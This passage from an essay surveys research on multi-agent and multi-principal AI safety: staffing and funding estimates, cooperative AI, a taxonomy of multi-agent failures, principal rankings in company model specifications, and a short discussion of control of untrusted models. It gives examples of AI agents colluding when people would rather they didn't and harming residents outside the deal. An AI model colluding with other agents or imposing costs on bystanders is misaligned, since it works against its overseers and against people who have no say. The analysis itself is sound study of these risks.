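### Counting people and money

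Arb Research estimates how many people work on each agenda, in full-time equivalents. This is the selection that bears most on the argument:

| Agenda in 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models by training on their outputs | more than 500 |
| Finding concepts inside models | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AI systems | 10–15 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AI systems | 10 |
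| Whose values AI should follow | 5–15 |
| Aligning AI to a social contract | 5–10 |
| Aligning AI to human practices and institutions | 5 |
| Theory of AI that accepts correction | 1–10 |
| AI scientists without goals of their own | 1–10 |

The five agendas about several principals or several systems have between 35 and 55 people in total. The first row alone has at least nine times as many. The true total for the five may be lower, because seven of the nine people listed under tools for multiple systems, including Critch, are also listed under theory.

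Comparing the five with the first row is a little unfair, because the people in that row mostly work on teams that turn a raw model into a product, and companies would employ most of them even if nobody worried about extinction. Next to other research that companies don't need for their products, the many-party agendas look fairly ordinary in size. They are much smaller than interpretability and somewhat larger than several theoretical programmes that alignment researchers have discussed for a decade or more.

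These figures are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says its staff are specialists in almost none of the subjects. In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a member of one listed group reported that the group's three entries had working links but made-up titles, apparently written by a language model.

Funding follows a similar pattern, with most of the industry paying for the work in the first row. DeepMind supports four of the five many-party agendas, OpenAI supports one, and Anthropic doesn't appear as a funder of any. The rest comes mainly from philanthropic funders such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and from ARIA, the British government's research agency. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with $15 million. By comparison, ARIA had committed £59 million by 2024 to AI with mathematical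 guarantees of safety, according to Delaney and colleagues.

The balance may have shifted since. In 2026, Anthropic alone published work on its office market, a study of agent teams and a paper on emerging multi-agent systems. In July of that year, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) made "Multi-Agent Stability" one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents and listed infrastructure and institutions for agents as a research area. Companies had started selling agents that interact with other companies' agents, which is enough to explain the new interest even if ARCHES had no influence on it.

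### The same idea by other routes

Critch acknowledged earlier thinking along these lines. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the term "ascended economy", coined in 2016 for a network of companies that runs without people and gradually drifts from what they value. It also credits Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book about how societies get stuck in arrangements nobody likes. AI Impacts, a research group, lists competition that leaves everyone worse off among its scenarios for AI catastrophe. Anyone who had read the earlier works could have arrived at much of the production web independently, so this listing is weak evidence of Critch's influence.

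The clearest parallel is cooperative AI. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. It covers cooperation between AI systems, between AI and people, and among people with AI's help. Its topics include how machines can understand one another, communicate, make commitments that others can trust, and build institutions. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents who cooperate well may do so at the expense of people outside the group, much as Critch did a month earlier when giving multi-agent learning a score of 2. Cooperative AI seems to have developed alongside ARCHES more than from it, because DeepMind researchers had been publishing on social dilemmas among learning agents since 2017, and Dafoe had co-written the earlier work on structural risk that Critch cites.

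The field's fullest account of the dangers is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Hammond and colleagues published in 2025. It distinguishes three ways for a group of agents to fail:

- Miscoordination: the agents want the same thing but get in each other's way, like North's pricing agent cutting the price of strawberries when the vans are full.
- Conflict: the agents want different things and fail to reach a deal, like North and South with their night vans.
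- Collusion: the agents cooperate when people would rather they didn't, like the pricing agents that avoid a price war.

It adds seven risk factors that can make any of these more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of trust and commitment, goals or abilities that appear only in the group as a whole, and security weaknesses that arise only with many agents.

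Selection pressure is the factor closest to the production web. But the three failure modes are ways for agents to fail one another, so the list tends to leave out harm to people who have no agent in the game, which is the harm Critch cares about most. In the altered version of the night vans, both companies earn the most by running at night, and the street's residents lose 4. The companies have no conflict, they coordinate perfectly well, and neither needs the other's cooperation to run at night, so the residents' loss doesn't fit neatly under any of the three modes.

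Two papers by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are the closest in language to ARCHES. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that most safety research assumes general intelligence will arrive as a single system. It considers the possibility that many weaker agents with different skills will reach that level together before any one of them does. It proposes that such agents trade in controlled markets with auditable records, reputation systems and human oversight. ARCHES allowed for this possibility, since a whole market can be prepotent by its definition, but Critch and Krueger expected a single powerful system to come first.

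*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as a series of decisions about who gets a task, who has authority and responsibility for it, and how the parties can establish trust. For example, when North's purchasing agent hires a haulage firm's agent, which hires a third agent, someone still has to be accountable if the strawberries rot. The paper's use of the word "delegation" is weak evidence that the argument influenced it, because economists and management scholars had studied delegation for decades, and the paper draws on their work.

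Some researchers think having many systems can reduce the danger. The machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author argue that if no single agent has enough power to destroy humanity, one failure needn't be fatal, and that agents that share power are less likely to all fail at once. They also propose an automated "moral parliament", in which an AI system consults the ethical beliefs of several stakeholders before it acts. This is multi/single delegation, like the residents' committee, although they list it under alignment. They thought a handful of people were working on machines that make moral decisions.

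### Ranking the people in a conversation

AI companies have had to settle a small version of the many-principals problem, since a chatbot usually serves more than one party. Suppose a retailer builds a customer service agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI company, the retailer and the shopper sometimes want conflicting things from the agent.

OpenAI's answer is its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, the model follows OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions (here, North's), then the user's. Text from a web page or another program has no authority by default. If North tells the agent to discuss only groceries and a shopper asks it for legal advice, the agent follows North's instruction.

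The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators such as North, and users. It gives them trust in roughly that order, but the ranking isn't strict, and some protections for users hold whatever the operator wants. An operator can divide authority among users, for instance by putting one in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its budget.

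Both documents mostly solve the problem by ranking the principals. In terms of Harsanyi's weighted sum, the higher principal gets nearly all the weight on any subject it has given instructions about. That works well when somebody clearly has the right to decide, but it doesn't help the residents' committee, whose vegans and meat eaters all have the same rank. Someone could make one of them the operator, but then they would disagree about who it should be.

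Anthropic's constitution covers people who aren't Claude's principals. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent their interests. An agent planning North's night vans under this rule would still work for North, but it would have to tell the residents the truth if they asked about the noise, and it might suggest quieter tyres.

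### Why the uptake was slow

One explanation is that the field neglected a hard problem. In the 2020 podcast interview, Critch illustrated this with a huge medical bill that arrives because nobody filled in the right form. Either the patient or the doctor's office could have checked, so it was nobody's job in particular. Companies will pay to fix a model that embarrasses them, but none of them is responsible for the economy in which all their models interact. Delaney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024, naming multi-agent safety as one of three areas where companies had published little and were unlikely to gain much more reason to. They suggested that it might advance slowly without money or work from governments, philanthropists or universities.

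The other explanation is that researchers considered the argument and decided that aligning single systems should come first. Shah, Christiano and Kosoy all gave detailed reasons for this, and the DeepMind review recorded the same objection, so these researchers can't have overlooked the problem. But they are only a few well-known people, and most of those 500 full-time equivalents probably never had to choose between the two views, because their employers had products to release.

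The second zero in Delaney and colleagues' table is for controlling untrusted AI, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned. Companies had published no papers on this up to July 2024. By late 2025, Arb Research's list of safety teams included a control team at Anthropic and a team at Google DeepMind that covered control. The list shows no team for interactions between AI systems at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind. (DeepMind has had a group for game theory and multi-agent research, but it didn't describe its work in terms of safety.) Companies can evidently start a new line of safety research within a year or so when their own staff find it urgent, which suggests that their slow start on interactions between AI systems was at least partly a choice.

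But control is also much easier to study. A company can test it internally on its own model and keep the benefit. Studying how North's agents interact with South's requires two companies willing to share information, and the people who benefit most may be neighbours who are customers of neither. The comparison can't show whether companies started with control because of reasoned judgement or poor incentives, since either would have led them to do so.

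Even Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES with Critch, did not work only on many-party research. Arb Research lists him among the people working on activation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal signals. Critch had rated interpretability as highly as any other research area, so this work is not a rejection of the paper's argument, but it does suggest that someone can accept the argument about many people and many systems and still spend much of their time on a single model.
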